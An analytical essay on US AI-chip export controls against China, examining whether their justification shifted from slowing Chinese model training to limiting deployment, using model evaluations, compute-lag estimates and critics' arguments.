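Some analysts once defended the chip controls as a way to slow Chinese training and now defend them as a way to limit Chinese deployment. They may have changed their aim, or only their view of how the controls achieve it. A government that wants its armed forces to stay ahead of China's might at first expect a chip shortage to leave China with worse models, and later expect it to leave China with fewer running copies of good ones. That government has kept its aim and concedes only that its forecast was wrong. If it comes to want a weaker Chinese economy for its own sake, its aim has changed, and it needs new arguments because Congress and allied governments accepted the controls for a different reason.

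BIS has made few forecasts that could turn out wrong, so most of the critics' charges fall on the controls' defenders outside government.

### Competitive models despite the controls

DeepSeek's R1 first led critics to say that Chinese companies could train competitive models despite the controls, and by the summer of 2026 they had stronger examples. On 16 July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship in Arena's broader text ranking, at 40% less cost. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3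 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Meituan, best known for food delivery, is a harder case for defenders of the controls. It claimed to have trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, entirely on Chinese processors. Fortune (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February, and quotes technology policy consultant Paul Triolo as saying this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022".

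The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts China further behind. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and so placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI treated the models as students and the test tasks as exam questions. It assumed that each model has a certain ability, that each task has a certain difficulty, and that the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

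probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times higher. The gap varied a lot by subject. V4 got 97% on a mathematics contest, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% on an unpublished programming test, compared with 78%. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked only about two months behind.

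CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in how far Chinese models appear to trail. The Decoder points out that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. But CAISI's estimate of eight months is in line with that of the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to 14.

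Some smaller estimates measure something else. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3% behind, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a test called LiveBench. A difference in scores is not a length of time, and it looks small near the top of a scale. By the same scores, DeepSeek's model missed 14% more of the available points than Anthropic's:

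(100 − 81.1) ÷ (100 − 83.4) ≈ 1.14

Kimi K3, released after CAISI's evaluation of V4, did not erase the American lead, at least in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Defenders of the controls reply that leaks and slow enforcement explain much of China's success. The largest example, from Lennart Heim in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is the about 3 million chip dies that TSMC made for Huawei through a Chinese front company, which gave China computing power equal to roughly 1 million H100s. Heim also blames the badly drawn 2022 limits, and says that Chinese firms stockpiled several years' supply of high-bandwidth memory because industry leaked the December 2024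 restrictions in July. The House Select Committee on the CCP also cites lawful purchases, rented chips, shell companies and smuggling. Kimi K3 may be another example. Chris McGuire told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that according to the White House, Moonshot had trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand. Moonshot had also allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

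Leaks explain DeepSeek's early models fairly well, but they cannot explain LongCat-2.0 if Meituan's claim is true. Defenders also cannot keep setting the leaks aside, because after four years a fair judgement of the controls has to include leaks as part of how the policy works in practice.

Defenders also say that the eight-month gap would be smaller without the controls. This is plausible, though nobody can test it. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes Chinese labs' shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as to the controls, so part of the gap would probably remain if Washington lifted every restriction.

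The controls did not stop China from training competitive models. But the training rationale was stronger than some of its defenders thought, and Heim conceded more than he needed to. He wrote in the spring of 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but by CAISI's measure it had not done so by the following April.

### What is a delay worth?

Even a control on training that works well only buys time, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that it falls by a factor of four each year. If China has a tenth of America's computing power and equally good methods, it then reaches each American level about 20 months later:

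log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years

If both countries also double their computing power every year, the lag shrinks to about 13 months:

log 10 ÷ log 8 ≈ 1.11 years

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why "only a delay" can mean different things. China stays 13 months behind for as long as it has a tenth of the United States' computing power, because the United States keeps advancing too. That is a lasting effect in a contest over who is ahead. But if officials fear one particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the benefit ends when China gets that ability, 13 months after the United States.

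Jason Hsu, a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, argues in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that denying chips works "more like a speed bump than a roadblock". Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society gives an extreme example of falling costs in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He says small versions of Alibaba's Qwen that run on an iPhone now perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier. If he is right, no export control can withhold that level of ability for long.

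Falling compute requirements also weaken the deployment rationale, which some people adopted because training had come to need too little compute to control. When a task takes fewer operations, each chip can support more agents, so a fixed stock of chips can do more work.

The newest models are an exception, since developers keep making them larger. McGuire notes that Kimi K3 is too big to run on an ordinary laptop or desktop. Running it requires data-centre chips, almost all of which are American. Moonshot also charges more for it than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models.

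McGuire thinks American politicians will not regulate AI properly while they fear that China might overtake them, so a delay that lengthened the US lead would let them write safety rules. Graylin, though he wants much narrower controls, accepts that they might give the United States and its allies time to prepare in a conflict.

But Graylin also gives reason to doubt that a lead of eight months has much military value, because the American armed forces can take longer than that to adopt a new model. He writes that certifying a model for their high-security use can take more than a year, and that according to recent reports they planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old.

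Officials conceded little in this shift, because they had asked for a delay. The senior official who said in January 2025 that every minute counted did not say how the country should use the time.

### Small yard, high fence

Biden officials described their policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning they would restrict only a few technologies, but restrict those severely. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo traces the doctrine to Sullivan's speeches of autumn 2022 and finds it hard to reconcile with the much wider aims Sullivan set out in the same months. He concludes that the yard soon grew to include whole supply chains, from chips to medicines and wind turbines. This is a fair reading of the speeches, though the chip rules never covered medicines or wind turbines.

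The deployment rationale broadens what the controls target even further, because most of the AI that China runs is civilian. Triolo writes that Beijing wants to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. He thinks controls that hinder this will look "mostly, if not entirely" like an attempt to slow China's economic development. Chan's description of Chinese policy partly supports this. The national programmes he names focus on manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and education, although China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI too.

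Critics can find their best evidence in Heim's own essay. He hardly mentions weapons in his argument. He imagines the larger American AI workforce in drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and research, and argues that the economic advantage compounds. He also says China loses by being unable to sell AI services to the rest of the world.

The usual reply is BIS's argument that a narrow military aim may need a broad rule, because military-civil fusion makes civilian and military computing in China so hard to separate.

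This reply works only if the harm to civilians is a side effect. Someone with a military aim would welcome an exemption for Chinese hospitals that nobody could abuse, but someone who wants the United States to outgrow China economically would see it as a loss. In November 2026, BIS made a similar exception when it exempted recommender systems from its rule on rented chips because it saw them as less of a security threat. Heim's essay gives no reason for such an exemption. Some outside advocates therefore do have an economic aim, which they don't hide, but the charge that the government has a hidden one is mostly unproven.

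Triolo is less convincing when he plays down the military aim. He says there is no evidence that any armed force has gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. That may be true, but if Graylin's information about Iran is correct, at least one armed force already uses such models to plan real operations.

Triolo also expects the United States to lose the support of its allies if its controls are broad. Japan and the Netherlands adopted limits on chipmaking equipment soon after the United States did in 2022. He reports that their governments and South Korea's still resent American pressure, and that neither Japan nor South Korea ever agreed to restrict memory in this way. This is good evidence of strain, but the disputes are about equipment and memory, and Triolo names no ally that objected to the deployment rationale. Still, allied governments would probably find it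 easier to defend limits on Chinese missiles than on Chinese chatbots.

Huang Jing of Shanghai International Studies University and the consultant Guo Haoning see a different shift in American policy. In *Future tech competition*, an article for the state-run China Daily, Huang and Guo (2025) argue that Washington moved in 2025 from a technology blockade to a plan for dominating world markets. They mention both the training and the running of Chinese models but attach no importance to the difference. They believe American officials still want to contain China's high-tech industry and have merely found a better method.

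Their essay wrongly describes the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which mainly subsidises American chip factories, as a ban on exports. A state newspaper also has an interest in presenting the controls as economic aggression. Still, American officials gave them plenty to cite when they defended the H20 sales as a way to keep Chinese developers addicted.

A senior Chinese trade official suggested in October 2025 that China's own controls had a narrower purpose, saying Beijing could not let its rare earths come back in missile guidance systems. Triolo contrasts this focus on military users with the broad American approach. But he also says China's licensing of rare earths disrupted commercial supply chains, so Beijing's claim to a narrow military purpose deserves as much scepticism as Washington's.

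### Older chips in large numbers

A government that wants to limit deployment also has to worry about weaker chips. Triolo says that Chinese firms can get "good enough" results by using more chips that fall below the American thresholds. Officials would then have reason to control the H20, gaming cards, memory and rented chips, with no obvious limit. McGuire proposes banning the use of American AI chips to run Chinese models anywhere in the world. Under that rule, a Brazilian hospital could not run Kimi K3 on its own Nvidia servers.

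The government has followed this logic only partly. It made H200 exports possible after restricting memory and before restricting rented chips.

Each extension costs American companies sales. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts that the United States should keep AI chips out of Chinese military systems. But ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Like supporters of the market-share rationale, ITIF worries that lost revenue will mean less American research. It also objects that the government changed the rules after Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with them, which would make any company hesitate to invest in a compliant chip.

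ITIF weakens its own case by calling the H20 comparable to the H100, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. If the two were comparable, BIS would have had good reason to ban the H20 in 2023. ITIF's prediction that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers had also not come true by July 2025. Chris Miller, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), found only one announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China. It involved 3,000 chips for Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement.

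China can make up for weak chips with large numbers only if it can get large numbers. Heim estimated in 2025 that it would take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. According to Miller, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. At Heim's ratio, and treating them all as 910Cs, they were worth about 67,000 B200s:

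200,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 67,000

China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, so most of its supply came from abroad, where American controls could limit it. This supports the deployment rationale, but it also confirms the critics' point that officials would have to restrict mediocre chips to curb deployment.

ITIF would rather restrict chipmaking equipment, arguing that it is easier to "control the fishing rod than the fish". Equipment controls limit how many chips China can make, and they don't require the US to keep adding weaker chips to the restricted list. Triolo, another critic of the chip rules, disagrees. He thinks equipment controls do some of the worst damage to American companies, and that every Chinese factory cut off from foreign tools becomes a place for Chinese toolmakers to improve their products.

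McGuire would widen the controls to cover running models, but Hsu sees the importance of deployment as a reason to return them largely to training. He argues that a finished model can run on less advanced hardware if there is enough of it and it is reliable. In his view, China's main constraints are now electricity, data centres, cooling, networks and organisations that know how to use AI, rather than chips. Withholding the H200 doesn't affect any of these, so he concludes that chip denial cannot by itself win a contest over deployment. He would aim the controls at advanced training systems, very large clusters, and military and surveillance uses.

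Some evidence supports Hsu's view. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have stood idle, partly because state-owned companies ran their data centres badly. He also suggests, on evidence he calls weak, that the controls made the problem worse by convincing Chinese leaders that chips were important, which led companies to buy chips they could not use.

But the developers with the most popular models have repeatedly run short of computing power. DeepSeek restricted access to its API after it released R1, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after it released Kimi K3 and blamed a lack of computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, rejects the emphasis on electricity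 because abundant power cannot replace missing chips and memory, which Qian still considers the main constraint on China.

Hsu is right that denying China chips is not enough, but he concluded too quickly that chips no longer hold it back. Idle chips in a badly run provincial data centre do not help Moonshot if it cannot use them, so a count of China's chips can overstate how much AI the country can deploy.

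### Moving goalposts

Triolo says that officials "changed the goalposts" when they revised the limits in 2023, and describes the restriction of the H20 in 2025 as a similar response. He combines a complaint about changing the rules with a more serious one, that defenders change the policy's purpose when the results disappoint them. BIS was still pursuing the same goal when it lowered a threshold because Nvidia had designed a chip to stay just under it. Companies may reasonably resent this, as ITIF does, but it doesn't show whether the policy has failed.

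A defender of the controls can explain almost any result. If Chinese models fall behind, the controls are working. If the models catch up, chips must have leaked and the controls should be stricter. If stricter controls don't help either, model quality was the wrong measure and deployment is what counts. Heim uses the last two explanations in his essay, first blaming leaks for China's progress and then writing that parity in models would be neither permanent nor "strategically decisive".

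The lack of numbers makes the problem worse. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer, though they implied that a larger lead is always better. Triolo says the government did no cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls, and asks what the controls have slowed and what the United States has gained.

However, that problem existed before the turn to deployment. No result could have shown whether the United States had reached Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead. Heim had also begun the turn before R1, so it was not simply a response to that model.

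Triolo's own test is not much better. Because Chinese companies keep releasing better models, he doubts that the controls have slowed China. But the controls have still slowed China if its models would have improved faster without them.

Supporters can also admit failures, as Miller did in July 2025. He judged the controls by China's ability to make chips, the quality of its models and its share of AI infrastructure abroad. He concluded that they had done well on chipmaking and infrastructure but had not seriously slowed the progress of Chinese models. He thought they might have affected deployment, but counted the idle data centres as evidence against this. Officials have occasionally committed to figures too, such as the 12-month lag in the diffusion rule. But BIS has never published a comparable target for China, and until it does, this criticism is justified.

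### Was computing power always the target?

Some defenders deny that they conceded anything. They say the controls were always about China's total computing power, which serves both training and deployment. David Feith made this case in June 2026 Senate testimony published by the Hudson Institute. He called computing power the factor most likely to decide the competition, because a country needs it to train larger models, run more experiments and deploy stronger systems. Miller writes that in 2022 advanced chips already looked essential for both "developing and deploying AI at scale".

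Heim explains why a policy of this kind could have almost no effect on individual models. He compares chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or supply a large market. Similarly, China can concentrate its chips on a few important training runs, but it then lacks chips for other developers, experiments and customers. Heim says that the United States has roughly ten times China's computing power, but his chart gives them shares of 77% and 12%, a ratio of about 6.4.

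Changes in the technology also support this view. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power.

| | Early 2024 | Late 2026 (projected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training | about 5% | 55% |

Pre-training is now a small part of what frontier developers do with their chips, so a rationale that covered only pre-training would leave out most of that use. Much of post-training consists of inference, so even a government that still only wanted to slow the development of frontier models would have to pay attention to inference chips. Officials who began to ask about memory bandwidth may simply have been responding to changes in the technology.

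But the claim that computing power was always the target fits Sullivan's speech better than it fits the 2022 rule, which let Nvidia sell China the H800 with the full computing power of an H100. Heim and Miller were also writing in 2025, when they already knew that Chinese models had become competitive.

Whether the move concedes anything depends on who is making the case. Since 2022, BIS has based its chip rules on the danger of military and intelligence uses. It has gradually added inference to its account of how chips contribute to those uses, which changes the mechanism but not the aim. Heim went further by suggesting that deployment across the whole economy may be the "true metric of AI leadership". That aim is at least partly new, and the argument that training and inference use the same chips doesn't justify it. Officials who allowed chip sales to protect Nvidia's market share also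 changed the aim, but in the opposite direction.

Early reports on the November 2026 rule suggest that export controls can still work by slowing training, as the older case for them held. An AFP article of 27 November, published in The Korea Times as *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, quotes Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, who expected acute short-term pressure on training large models and building data centres. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, said that firms building AI into their products had felt almost nothing, since few of them train models. Eight days is too short to judge, and such firms may suffer later if the developers whose models they use have to ration access or raise prices. On the same day Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might fall up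 to nine months behind. If they do, and the chip shortage is the cause, the controls will have worked by slowing training, an effect that many of their defenders had stopped counting on.
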